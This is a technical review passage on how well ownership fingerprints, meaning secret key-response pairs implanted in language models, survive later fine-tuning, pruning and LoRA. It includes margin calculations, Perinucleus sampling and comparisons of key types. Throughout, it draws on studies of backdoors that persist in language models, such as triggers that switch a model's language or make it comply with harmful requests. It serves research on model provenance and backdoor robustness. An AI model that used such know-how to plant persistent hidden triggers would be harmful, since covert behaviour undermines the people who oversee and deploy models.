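*FPEdit* probably didn't test a lone pair, so these failures don't prove that a lone pair is fragile. Its FSR is an average over ten queries per key, so a single key could score only multiples of 10%, not 24% or 3%. Scores in steps of 1% suggest about ten keys. If so, the zeros mean that whole sets of pairs were forgotten, and being part of a set didn't protect any of them.

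*EverTracer* (2025) reports a similar collapse for Chain & Hash, the Microsoft method whose ten questions got near-certain responses before any later training. After LoRA fine-tuning on ShareGPT, Dolly or Alpaca, its FSR was close to 0%. Xu and colleagues' fingerprint lasted better overall, but its FSR also fell to 0% in some Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

Calculations that treat pairs as independent underestimate how often a whole set is lost. If each of ten pairs had an independent 70% chance of surviving, all ten would be lost only about six times in a million. Complete losses are far more common than that, so the pairs in a set must often fail for a shared reason. They have similar keys, the model learned them in the same training run, and they go through the same fine-tuning.

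### From ten pairs to thousands

Earlier studies of how backdoors survive fine-tuning used very few backdoors. Nasery and colleagues cite a well-known study that used only two and found that backdoors resist further training as long as the trainer doesn't know the trigger. To test whether thousands would be as resilient, they inserted different numbers of pairs into Llama 3.1 8B, using natural English keys and unlikely but sensible responses, then fine-tuned the model for two passes over the Alpaca instruction dataset. When they inserted 1,024 pairs, 77% survived, and the rate was lower with 8,192 but still above 60%.

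In absolute terms, the larger set did much better, with more than 4,900 surviving pairs against about 790. The owner had added 7,168 pairs and gained at least 4,100 survivors, so the extra pairs brought in survivors at a rate of about 58%. In general, if $r(M)$ is the retention rate for a set of $M$ pairs, the number of survivors is

$$S(M) = M\,r(M).$$

The number of pairs retained keeps rising as long as the retention rate falls proportionally more slowly than the set grows. Here the set grew eightfold while the rate fell by roughly a fifth.

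Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with smaller sets in *From Construction to Injection*. They inserted 10, 50, 100 or 200 pairs into Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by model editing, which calculates a change to selected weights instead of running ordinary fine-tuning. Each key mixes words from several languages, and any of several preset responses counts as correct. They then pruned the model, removing 40% of the weights in the parts they targeted, and tested it again.

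| Pairs inserted | Change to the model | FSR before | Retention rate | Pairs retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Li and colleagues) | Pruning | 100% | 90% | 9 |
| 50 (Li and colleagues) | Pruning | 100% | 85.6% | about 43 |
| 100 (Li and colleagues) | Pruning | 98% | 82.4% | about 82 |
| 200 (Li and colleagues) | Pruning | 96.8% | 75.8% | about 152 |
| 1,024 (Nasery and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | not comparable | 77% | about 790 |
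| 8,192 (Nasery and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | not comparable | over 60% | over 4,900 |

Only rows from the same study can be compared, because pruning and fine-tuning damage a model in different ways. Within each study, the damaged model recalled a larger share of the pairs when the set was smaller. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model learned a smaller share of the pairs in larger sets, and it also lost more of what it had learned. After pruning, the FSR was 90% of its earlier value for ten pairs and 78% for 200.

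Li and colleagues suggest that more pairs make the optimisation harder and leave some associations less robust. Another possible cause is that the keys beyond the original ten, which they wrote with the help of a language model, are worse. Still, this is the closest available test of the claim about small budgets at the sizes owners use, and its result contradicts the claim.

### Thinner margins

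Nasery and colleagues explain the falling retention rate by how firmly the model learns each pair. The useful quantity is the margin, the gap between the log-probability of the right response and that of its strongest rival:

$$m_i = \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \max_{v \neq y_i} \log p_\theta(v \mid x_i).$$

For a one-token response and greedy decoding, the model answers correctly whenever the margin $m_i$ is above zero. Later training raises or lowers the margin. If it lowers the margin by $\delta_i$, the pair survives when $m_i > \delta_i$.

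Regularisation makes margins thinner as the set grows. After each update, Nasery and colleagues move the weights 75% of the way back towards their original values. Let $d$ be the distance the weights have moved from the original and $u$ the latest update. Each step then gives

$$d \leftarrow 0.25\,(d + u).$$

If $u$ stays roughly constant, $d$ settles at $u/3$, so the weights can never move much further from the original than a third of one update. The researchers use the Adam optimiser, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate and only weakly on the number of pairs in the batch. As a result, 8,192 pairs share about the same total change in the weights as 1,024 pairs. This account is simplified, because real updates vary from step to step, but it fits the lower average probability that the researchers measured in larger sets. More of the pairs in those sets were close to being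 forgotten.

A small reduction in the margin is enough to explain the fall in retention. Suppose the damage $\delta_i$ is normally distributed across pairs. A retention rate of 77% then means that the typical margin exceeds the average damage by 0.74 standard deviations, while a rate of 60% means that the difference is only 0.25. The drop between the two sets therefore corresponds to a margin smaller by about half a standard deviation.

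Several other results support this explanation. Nasery and colleagues found that forgotten pairs already had a higher loss than retained ones after insertion, before any later training. Retention at 1,024 pairs was 97.1% without regularisation and 77% with it. Retention also fell faster for random responses, which start from a much lower probability, so training has to raise it further.

Those findings are mostly correlations, but Li and colleagues changed the margin directly. While inserting the pairs, they penalised the model whenever the right response failed to beat its strongest rival by a set amount. Requiring a moderate margin helped pairs survive pruning, but requiring a very large one made survival worse and also harmed ordinary performance. This may be because forcing such a wide gap produces a solution that small changes in the weights easily disrupt. Survival therefore depends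 on more than the margin at release, because $\delta_i$ also depends on how the model stores the pair.

An owner can't easily pick out the weak pairs before inserting them. When measured with the original model, the keys and responses of forgotten pairs were much like those of retained pairs. After insertion, though, the owner can measure the probability of every response and identify which pairs are at risk before releasing the model.

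### Larger and smaller models

Nasery and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. With 8,192 pairs, the smallest model retained close to 50%, somewhat less than the largest. With 1,024 pairs, the smaller models retained more than the largest. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. If crowding thins the margins, we might expect a larger model to retain more pairs, because it has more weights to store them in.

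The results do rule out the idea that retention depends only on the number of pairs per parameter. A 1-billion-parameter model with 1,024 pairs has the same number of pairs per parameter as an 8-billion-parameter model with 8,192, but the small model retained more than 77% and the large one a little over 60%. The number of pairs seems to matter in its own right, which makes sense if the limit comes from how far regularisation lets the weights move rather than how many weights there are.

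*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which uses a separate network to generate the weight changes that carry a fingerprint, found a mild effect in the other direction. It fine-tuned ten successfully fingerprinted variants of each model for three passes over the data, then counted how many still had a working fingerprint. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters kept nearly all their fingerprints, while a Qwen model with 0.5 billion was slightly more vulnerable. These counts are of whole fingerprints rather than individual pairs, and ten variants per model give only a rough estimate. Model size doesn't appear to reliably predict how well a fingerprint will last.

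### Why both sides can seem right

The margin also helps reconcile the evidence from small and large sets. The number of pairs affects a pair's survival only by changing how firmly the model learns that pair and how much later training disturbs it. In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, the weights changed less per pair when the set was larger, so the pairs were weaker. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a smaller set gave the model fewer updates and less practice with the shared response. That could have left their lone pairs with thin margins, although they didn't measure this. Cai and colleagues showed the model a lone pair many times, and the pair survived.

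A lone pair may well be stronger than a pair in a set, because the owner can use the whole allowed change in the weights for it. But if it fails, the owner has no other pair to test. An owner who retains 77% of 1,024 pairs still has 788, while an owner with one pair and the same retention rate loses the entire fingerprint 23% of the time.

This is probably why the intuition about small budgets has lasted. Owners do lose small fingerprints more often, even if each pair is just as durable. Xu and colleagues wanted ten pairs to provide a buffer, but that works only to the extent that the pairs fail independently. Ten pairs that share a format, a response and a training run may all fail at once, as the collapses in *FPEdit* and *EverTracer* suggest.

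### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the number of pairs from one to 100 while holding the exposures per pair fixed. Xu and colleagues changed the number of training instances and the budget together. Nasery and colleagues stopped training when the loss was low enough, so the number of exposures could have differed between sets. Li and colleagues came closest, but their sets ranged from 10 to 200 pairs, they edited the weights instead of training the model, and they tested pruning instead of fine-tuning.

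A proper test would give every key its own response and use the same kind of key throughout. It would also use the same total amount of ordinary data however many pairs are trained, because five ordinary examples per pair, as in Xu and colleagues' recipe, would regularise a large set more than a small one. If each update includes every pair, averaging the loss gives a pair in a set of 100 a hundredth of the weight that a lone pair gets. Summing the loss keeps each pair's full weight, but the total gradient grows with the set. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice matters.

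The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. One fine-tuned copy gives 100 results for a set of 100 pairs, although they aren't independent, but only one yes-or-no result for a single pair. A researcher would need about 60 independent runs for each number of pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 70% and 90%, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 70% from 80% would take nearly 300. Xu and colleagues had five. Inserting a pair takes little compute, but every run also needs its own downstream fine-tuning, which takes much more.

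Measuring margins would make this more practical, because each run would show how much of the margin fine-tuning had removed, even when the response stayed the same. Far fewer runs might then be enough. The measurements would also show directly whether a lone pair starts with a smaller margin, loses more of it, or neither.

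## How do the size and kind of later training data affect forgetting?

Fine-tuning a model on more data erases more pairs, but each additional example has less effect than the one before. The content of the data can matter more than the amount. In one experiment, 2,000 examples that directly opposed a backdoor almost eliminated it, while a million ordinary text samples only weakened a similar one. Published fingerprint tests also use far less data than many real descendants of a model are trained on.

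### How a model forgets a key it never sees

Downstream data doesn't contain the keys, so it doesn't directly train the model to stop giving the responses. The model still forgets pairs because the weights that produce a fingerprint response also help answer ordinary prompts, and every update adjusts those weights to suit the ordinary prompts.

Let $L_{\text{key}}$ be the loss on a fingerprint pair, $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on a batch of new data, and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a small step of plain gradient descent on the new batch, the loss on the pair changes by about

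$$\Delta L_{\text{key}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{key}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

Training on a new batch strengthens a memorised pair if the batch's gradient points in a similar direction to the pair's, weakens it if the two gradients point in opposing directions, and has very little effect if they are unrelated. Most single updates have a tiny effect on any one pair, but fine-tuning involves thousands of updates.

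A toy model shows how this can erase a response. Suppose the next token can only be the fingerprint response A or an ordinary word B. The model represents each prompt as a vector $h$ of length 1, and A's score leads B's by $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. The probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$. On the key, A starts with a probability of 0.80, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39.

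Next, we train the model on an ordinary prompt whose correct next word is B. The model initially gives A and B a probability of 0.50 each on this prompt, and the prompt's vector overlaps slightly with the key's, with a dot product of 0.2. At a learning rate of 1, one step cuts A's lead by 0.5 on the ordinary prompt and by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ on the key. The probability of the key's response, A, falls from 0.80 to 0.78. After seven such prompts, each unrelated to the others, it is 0.67. After fourteen, it is just below 0.50, so greedy decoding returns B.

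Repeating one ordinary prompt does much less harm, because the updates shrink as the model learns the prompt. After $t$ repetitions, A's lead on the prompt has fallen by roughly $\ln t$, so its lead on the key has fallen by only about $0.2 \ln t$. It would take about a thousand repetitions to reduce the lead on the key as much as fourteen new prompts did. A real network isn't linear and has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and some of its updates will strengthen the key by chance. But its updates also shrink as it learns the new data.

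A model can forget memorised examples even when later data doesn't contradict them. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether privacy attacks could still detect examples that a model had seen early in training. Image, speech and language models all became less vulnerable to the attacks over time. The researchers suggest that randomness in training, such as the order of the data, may be partly responsible.

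### What a logarithmic curve implies

Nasery and colleagues measured the effect of size by fine-tuning a fingerprinted model on different numbers of Alpaca examples. They found that retention falls almost logarithmically with that number. For $N$ examples, such a curve has the form

$$r(N) \approx a - b\log_{10} N,$$

so every tenfold increase in data costs the same $b$ percentage points. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 does as much damage as going from 5,000 to 50,000, although the second increase adds ten times as many examples.

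Nasery and colleagues found that a model retained 77% of 1,024 pairs after training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in examples lowers retention by ten percentage points. Retention would then be 67% after 520,000 examples and 57% after 5.2 million. This would be good for an owner, because more than half the pairs would survive a hundredfold increase in later training.

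However, the true curve must flatten at both ends, because extending the trend with these invented numbers would put retention above 100% for fewer than about 260 examples and below zero for more than 2.6 trillion. The margins discussed earlier suggest why the curve could look straight in between. Light training erases only the few pairs with the thinnest margins, heavier training reaches the many pairs with typical margins, and very heavy training has only the strongest pairs left to erase. On a logarithmic scale this gives an S-shape, which looks like a line over a short stretch near its middle. Extrapolating from a test that covers only the upper part of the S would underestimate later losses.

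Alpaca has only 52,000 examples, so anyone who trains on more must repeat them or add different data, and the curve does not cover either change.

### A backdoor at 512,000 examples

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested how backdoors hold up as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. They used a different kind of model, BERT, which has 110 million parameters and was typically fine-tuned to classify text. They planted nine triggers in it, then fine-tuned copies to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, repeatedly doubling the number of reviews from 1,000 to 512,000. For each trigger, they counted how many times they had to insert it into a review to change the model's verdict.

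For most triggers, this number barely changed while the dataset was small. It began to rise at about 128,000 reviews, by which point the model had badly forgotten some triggers. At 512,000, the backdoor no longer worked. A researcher who stopped at 64,000 reviews could easily have concluded that the triggers were permanent.

Shen and colleagues also trained one copy for 25 passes over the same data. The triggers weakened in the early passes and then levelled off. If this run used their standard sample of 8,000 reviews, the model processed 200,000 reviews, counting repeats, without severe forgetting. Training on 128,000 different reviews had badly damaged some triggers. They explain that repetition adds no new information once the model has converged, whereas a larger dataset keeps changing the model. This matches the toy model, in which new prompts did far more damage than repeated ones.

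The triggers didn't weaken in a consistent order. After 8,000 reviews, "Don Quixote" needed nearly twice as many insertions as an emoticon, but after 16,000 the emoticon needed far more. The datasets contained different reviews, which probably pushed the weights in different directions. These results show that a long period of stability doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last, but they don't give a threshold for fingerprints, because the triggers had to work inside any review and BERT is tiny by current standards.

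### What the later data teaches

Nasery and colleagues found that training on MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, erased fewer pairs than training on Alpaca, even though MathInstruct is about five times as large. They attribute this to MathInstruct's prompts being less similar to the fingerprint keys. The keys were natural English sentences, and Alpaca consists of everyday English requests, so training on Alpaca changes how the model continues prompts similar to the keys.

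General instruction datasets also differ in how much forgetting they cause. In *FPEdit*'s LoRA tests of under-trained tokens on Llama 3 8B Instruct, ShareGPT erased almost everything, while Dolly, also with 15,000 examples, left an FSR of 74%. Xu, Yan and colleagues likewise found ShareGPT much more destructive than Dolly on WizardMath. But ShareGPT's conversations tend to be longer than Dolly's single answers, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference.

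Later training data can contain a trigger word many times without erasing the backdoor. Shen and colleagues used ordinary words as triggers and measured how many insertions each needed, on average, to work after the model was trained on 8,000 Amazon reviews. "The" appeared 40,124 times in those reviews and needed only 1.72 insertions. "Great" appeared 2,886 times but needed 8.40, and "bad" appeared 931 times and needed 14.8. The model had to learn what "great" and "bad" mean for a review's verdict, so training was more likely to change how it handled those words than how it handled "the". The task seems to have mattered more than raw frequency, though there were exceptions such as "disappointed", which needed only 2.58 insertions.

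Data that teaches the opposite of a backdoor is the extreme case. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia 6.9B, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on Alpaca. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger. A copier who doesn't know a fingerprint's responses can't design data like this, but ordinary training could have a similar effect if it discouraged the kind of answer the fingerprint uses. One example might be training a model never to reply with a single unexplained word.

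Later training may cause more forgetting when the model has to memorise new material. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids* (2024), Chen, Geng and colleagues had language models memorise arbitrary facts and then trained them on other datasets. The models forgot most when the later data also consisted of facts to memorise. Mixing in random word sequences or general text reduced the forgetting. A fingerprint pair is much like an arbitrary fact, so a second owner who adds new pairs could make the model forget more of the original ones than you would expect from the number added.

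### Ten questions after medical training

Russinovich and colleagues tested their ten-question fingerprints against some of the longer fine-tuning runs in the field. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on Alpaca and then on ChatDoctor, a set of about 100,000 medical conversations, and the instruction-tuned version on ChatDoctor only. With three passes over each dataset, the base model processed about 456,000 training instances.

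They report how many trials an owner needs for a 99% chance of getting at least two different correct responses, rather than the FSR. One trial appears to be a full round of the ten questions, because a single question can't give two responses. They repeated the test with seven kinds of added instruction.

| Model and later training (Russinovich and colleagues) | Questions | Trials, no added instruction | Trials, seven added instructions |
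|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Alpaca | Random | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Base, Alpaca then ChatDoctor | Random | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| Base, Alpaca | Sensible | 2 | 1 to 270 |
| Base, Alpaca then ChatDoctor | Sensible | 3 | 3 to 35 |
| Instruction-tuned, ChatDoctor | Random | 25 | 1 to 8 |
| Instruction-tuned, ChatDoctor | Sensible | 1 | 1 to 2 |

The safest reading of the figures from Russinovich and colleagues is that neither random nor sensible questions withstand fine-tuning better in general. Random questions did better in the base model but worse in the instruction-tuned model, where they needed up to 25 trials and sensible ones never needed more than two. Russinovich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random questions withstand fine-tuning better, and they cite the instruction-tuned figures as an example.

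They also write that ChatDoctor training after Alpaca often maintains or even improves the fingerprint. But in their table, the number of trials rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons and fell in the other, from 270 to 24. So further training on a different subject continued to weaken the fingerprint, though usually not by much.

The number of trials makes a fingerprint look stronger than an FSR would. Suppose that each of the ten questions has the same probability $p$ of getting the right response in any one round. To have a 99% chance of at least two successes after $T$ rounds, the owner needs

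$$1-(1-p)^T \approx 0.504.$$

One trial therefore corresponds to a success rate of at least 50%, two to about 30%, six to 11%, and 25 to 3%. At 270 trials the rate is about 0.3%, which is little better than chance. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives each response once in 1,000 attempts. Such a model would produce at least two of the ten responses within 270 rounds about 72% of the time. The fingerprint that needed 270 trials had therefore effectively failed, although it was well within their limit of 1,000.

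This helps explain why the same method collapsed in *EverTracer*'s tests. *PREE* (2025), which introduces another competing fingerprint, reports a similar collapse. A model that needs 25 trials would look almost as bad in either paper's tests. But this can't explain the whole collapse, because the base model needed only one trial after Alpaca. Some of the difference may come from how the other teams implemented the method. In *PREE*'s experiments, the method scored 0% on Qwen 2.5 before any later training, so their version hadn't worked on that model to begin with.

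### Examples, updates and learning rate

A dataset's size says little by itself about how much a model will change. With $N$ examples, $E$ passes and $B$ examples per batch, the number of updates is

$$S = \frac{NE}{B}.$$

Three passes over Alpaca take about 2,400 updates with a batch size of 64 and 19,500 with a batch size of 8, and the learning rate scales each update. So two researchers can both report that a fingerprint survived training on Alpaca, even if one trained the model much more than the other.

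Comparisons between datasets often change several of these quantities at once. *EverTracer* used 6,000 examples from ShareGPT, 15,000 from Dolly and 52,000 from Alpaca, but made two passes over the two smaller datasets and one over Alpaca. The Alpaca set was almost nine times the size of the ShareGPT set, but the model processed only about four times as many examples in the Alpaca run. The datasets also differ in content, so these runs can't isolate the effect of size.

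Xu, Yan and colleagues varied size within each dataset in their WizardMath tests. The larger Alpaca sample erased far more of the directly inserted fingerprint than the smaller one, but the larger Dolly sample erased less. Large variation between runs is a more plausible explanation for the Dolly result than a protective effect of more data, and a single run per setting is too few to measure a trend.

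Two experiments by Souly and colleagues show how poorly the number of examples predicts forgetting. In one, they taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At their stated batch size of 32, this is 3,125 updates. (Their caption gives 32,000, which doesn't fit.)

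In the other experiment, they planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B near the end of its original training, using five batches of poisoned text. They then completed the original schedule with clean text, which took about 1,000 updates of 1,024 samples each, or roughly two billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, approximately logarithmically, and the backdoor was still partly effective at the end. Pythia had processed ten times as many samples as Llama, but in a third as many updates and at the lowest learning rates of its schedule. The models and backdoors also differed, so the results don't show which factor mattered most.

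Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, but they decayed at different speeds during at least 1,700 further updates on clean text. One version's success rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 updates. So neither a backdoor's success at release nor its success after a short period of further training predicts how long it will last. The researchers decline to draw a general rule from only three cases.

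Forgetting also depends on which weights the recipient trains. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training can change 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two added matrices, which together contain only about 65,500 numbers if each is eight numbers wide. Because LoRA changes fewer numbers, it might be expected to disturb fewer pairs. *FPEdit*'s results are consistent with this. Its own fingerprint had an average retention rate of 98.25% after full training and 99.58% after LoRA. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the fingerprint based on under-trained tokens was also retained better after LoRA than after full training, which erased it completely.

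LoRA can still erase a fingerprint, because the added matrices act on every prompt, including the keys. *PREE* continued LoRA training until the loss on the new data stopped falling, which almost completely erased both the Chain & Hash fingerprint and the one from *Instructional Fingerprinting*.

### How far the tests fall short of real training

Most fingerprint tests train the model further on between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand examples, and the standard datasets have hardly changed. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) still makes three passes over Alpaca or ChatDoctor, as Russinovich and colleagues did. Even if every Alpaca example contained 200 tokens, three passes would total only about 31 million tokens.

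Actual descendants of Llama 2 7B have often been trained on far more data. *AttnDiff* (2026) lists the amounts for six of them, along with a score for how similar each model's weights are to the original's.

| Descendant of Llama 2 7B (*AttnDiff*) | Later training, tokens | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Finance | 5 million | 0.998 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 |
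| Chinese LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 0.939 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.530 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 |

Llemma's training was more than 20,000 times as long as three passes over Alpaca, so an owner who wanted to predict retention in a model like that would have to extend the logarithmic curve by more than four orders of magnitude. This would probably be unwise, because the similarity scores barely change in the first 1.8 billion tokens, then fall sharply somewhere between 13 billion and 500 billion. Typical fingerprint tests cover only the range in which the weights have hardly changed.

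Current post-training also combines more than one kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cursor's Composer 2 as the product of further pretraining, a short supervised stage and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In the paper's tests on three coding models, 3,000 supervised updates cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and 150 steps of reinforcement learning then changed it by no more than one percentage point in the main test. Supervised training therefore looks more dangerous to a fingerprint than reinforcement learning, but a commercial developer might run many more than 150 steps.

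Researchers can't fill this gap by testing existing models such as Llemma and Code Llama, because these descend from releases that contained no fingerprint. They would have to insert the pairs first and then pay for hundreds of billions of tokens of further training, or persuade a developer already planning such training to start from a fingerprinted copy.

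## Which keys and responses last longest?

Random strings make durable keys, but a host can easily filter them out. Natural sentences are much harder to filter, but a model soon forgets them if the response is arbitrary. They last far longer if the response is one the model might have given anyway, though a match is then weaker evidence that the model carries the fingerprint.

### Short keys and random strings

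The shortest keys are single rare tokens. *GradSentry* (2026) gives "cf" and "mn" as examples from BadNets, an early attack that inserts such tokens into ordinary text. Xu and colleagues found that models learned pairs with single-token keys poorly and lost them more easily in fine-tuning than pairs with longer keys.

A likely reason is that most of the prompt is still ordinary text, so ordinary training disturbs the response. In the toy model of forgetting, fourteen ordinary prompts erased the response when each overlapped with the key by 0.2. Ten would be enough at an overlap of 0.3. It would take 139 at an overlap of 0.02, which might be about right for a key unlike any normal text.

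A one-token key is also hard to keep secret. Llama 3's vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens, so a host could try them all. Users will sometimes type a key such as "cf" as an abbreviation.

Nasery and colleagues tested much longer random keys, one of which begins "bg char casinos nationally dresses lbs". These keys, paired with random responses, lasted better than English keys. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning hardly changes a model's behaviour on prompts so unlike the training data.

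Some of this durability may come from models learning a broad rule, which could last longer than an exact pair but would make the fingerprint weaker proof of ownership. *ImF* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) examined published models that carry Xu and colleagues' scrambled-string fingerprint. The models sometimes gave the hedgehog response to a decryption request with only a few scrambled characters in it, and to about 3% of ordinary queries.

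Random keys are also conspicuous. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* used GPT-5 mini to detect suspicious prompts and responses. The model flagged Xu and colleagues' keys and responses, while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of normal ones. It missed every natural key and most natural responses. Russinovich and colleagues still recommend random keys for general-purpose models, because real users send these models odd inputs such as web addresses and encoded data, and a host that blocked everything strange would turn some of those users away.

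### Natural keys with arbitrary responses

To make a natural key, Nasery and colleagues pick a common English word and ask a language model to write a sentence that starts with it. Russinovich and colleagues choose topics at random and have the model write questions about them, aiming for sensible questions that people rarely ask. A rare subject makes it less likely that a user will ask the question by accident or that later training data will cover the subject. But the question shares its grammar and most of its words with ordinary prompts, so training on those prompts can still affect the model's response to it.

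In Nasery and colleagues' work, the pairs that harmed the model's ordinary performance, once there were more than about 256 of them, were those whose response had nothing to do with the key. For example, one key is a sentence about proteins as the building blocks of life, and its random response is a sentence about Le Corbusier's architecture. Such pairs do harm because they disturb the model's answers to similar prompts.

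Later instruction tuning tends to erase pairs with random responses, because almost every example trains the model to continue ordinary English sensibly. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset, Nasery and colleagues' model retained 77% of 1,024 pairs with unlikely but sensible responses, but only 8.9% of pairs with random responses.

Half-garbled keys seem to combine the faults of natural and random ones. Nasery and colleagues raised the temperature at which a model wrote the keys from 0.5 to 1,000, which took them from normal sentences to random tokens. Half-garbled keys damaged benchmark scores more than natural ones did, and only completely random keys did less damage than natural ones. Half-garbled keys would also be easier to filter than natural ones.

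Rare-subject questions outlasted random questions in Russinovich and colleagues' instruction-tuned model but not in their base model. Natural keys can also last. *FPEdit* inserts natural-language pairs by editing selected weights, and these pairs had the near-perfect retention described earlier.

### How Perinucleus sampling picks a response

Nasery and colleagues choose sensible but unlikely responses with a method called Perinucleus sampling. In text generation, the "nucleus" is the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $t$. Perinucleus sampling takes the response from just outside this group.

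The owner gives the key to the original model, before inserting any fingerprint, and ranks every possible next token by probability. Write $p_{(j)}$ for the probability of the token ranked $j$. The nucleus ends at rank

$$i = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{(j)} \ge t\Big\}.$$

The owner then picks a whole number $r$ at random from 1 to $k$ and uses the token ranked $i + r$ as the response. The width $k$ is the number of candidate tokens.

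Suppose the key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", with $t = 0.8$ and $k = 3$. The probabilities below are invented.

| Rank | Next token | Probability | Running total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | 0.58 | 0.58 | nucleus |
| 2 | for | 0.15 | 0.73 | nucleus |
| 3 | within | 0.09 | 0.82 | nucleus ends here |
| 4 | throughout | 0.05 | 0.87 | candidate |
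| 5 | as | 0.03 | 0.90 | candidate |
| 6 | when | 0.02 | 0.92 | candidate |
| 7 onwards | all others | 0.08 | 1.00 | excluded |

If the random draw gives $r = 2$, the response is "as". Nasery and colleagues' real example for this key, "as enzymes in the body", begins with the same word. A reader would notice nothing odd about it, but the original model would usually have continued the key differently.

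With $t = 0.8$, no response can have a probability above 0.2, and the average was 0.014. The researchers chose the settings by measuring harm to ordinary performance. Benchmark scores changed little up to $t = 0.9$ and dropped sharply above it. They also stayed flat for widths up to about 10.

### Why a half-expected response lasts

In the worked example, training has to raise the probability of "as" from 0.03 to perhaps 0.9, a rise of 5.7 in log-odds, compared with 14 for a random token. The easier response therefore tends to end up with a larger margin over other tokens. Later training is also less likely to push its probability back down, because it's a reasonable way to continue the sentence. Nasery and colleagues likewise attribute the better retention to responses that are closer to normal text. In their experiments, Perinucleus pairs outlasted even random keys with random responses.

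Another of their tests measured how much of the weight change from fingerprinting can be removed before these pairs fail. They averaged the weights of a fingerprinted model equally with those of the clean original, which halves that change. The model still gave the right response to 74% of 1,024 keys, but only to 12% when a fifth of the change remained. They didn't run this test with random responses, so it can't show how much the choice of response contributes to this robustness.

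Responses last longer when the model being fingerprinted already gives them a higher probability. Nasery and colleagues also used smaller models to choose the responses for an 8-billion-parameter model. Benchmark scores stayed the same, but retention fell. The geometric mean of the larger model's initial probabilities was about 0.6% for responses it had chosen itself, 0.4% for those from a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.2% for those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Using a smaller model to choose responses therefore saves computing time but makes the pairs less durable.

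But initial probability can't be the whole explanation, since it barely distinguished forgotten pairs from retained ones in the same set. Its range within one set may be too narrow to show the effect. Retention may also depend on how well the response fits the key, with initial probability only a rough measure of that fit.

### What plausibility costs

An unrelated model might also continue the protein sentence with "as", but it would almost never start writing about Le Corbusier. Nasery and colleagues checked several public models without the fingerprint, and most gave the Perinucleus responses a probability well below 0.1. The secret random draw adds some protection, because the probabilities of the three candidates can't add up to more than 1, so an unrelated model can give the chosen one a probability of at most a third on average. A larger $k$ lowers this limit but also brings in less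 likely responses, which do more harm.

Natural keys can weaken the proof of ownership even when the responses come from a fixed list. A phrase such as "Sure", from Russinovich and colleagues' list, is a more natural reply to a real question than to a string of random tokens. Before they inserted any fingerprint, their four models were between 8 and 1,200 times more likely to give the right response to a natural question than to a random key.

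A rough calculation suggests that plausibility is still worth its cost when the key is natural. If unrelated models give these responses about the same probability as the original model did, a Perinucleus match provides the 7.4 bits calculated earlier, against about 17 for a random token. Multiplying by the retention rates gives

$$0.77 \times 7.4 \approx 5.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.089 \times 17 \approx 1.5$$

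bits for each pair inserted. The sensible responses individually prove less, but after fine-tuning they leave the owner with nearly four times as much evidence.

### Longer responses

A longer response could make a match more convincing, because an unrelated model would have to reproduce every word. Nasery and colleagues found that when the response is an unrelated English sentence, the model's ordinary performance suffers more as the response gets longer. They avoid most of this harm by choosing only the first token with Perinucleus sampling and letting the original model complete the sentence with its most likely tokens, so that only the first token is surprising. They did not measure how response length affects retention.

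Longer responses are probably more fragile if the owner requires an exact match. If each token independently had a 99% chance of surviving fine-tuning, a 12-token response would survive 89% of the time and a 100-token response only 37%.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* contains the closest test of this, which adapted Nasery and colleagues' method to instruction-tuned models. It used 1,024 prompts from the Dolly dataset as keys and placed the unlikely token third in each response. One of the published responses is nearly 80 words long. Verification required about 401 exact matches and failed after 17 of 18 fine-tuning runs on three models.

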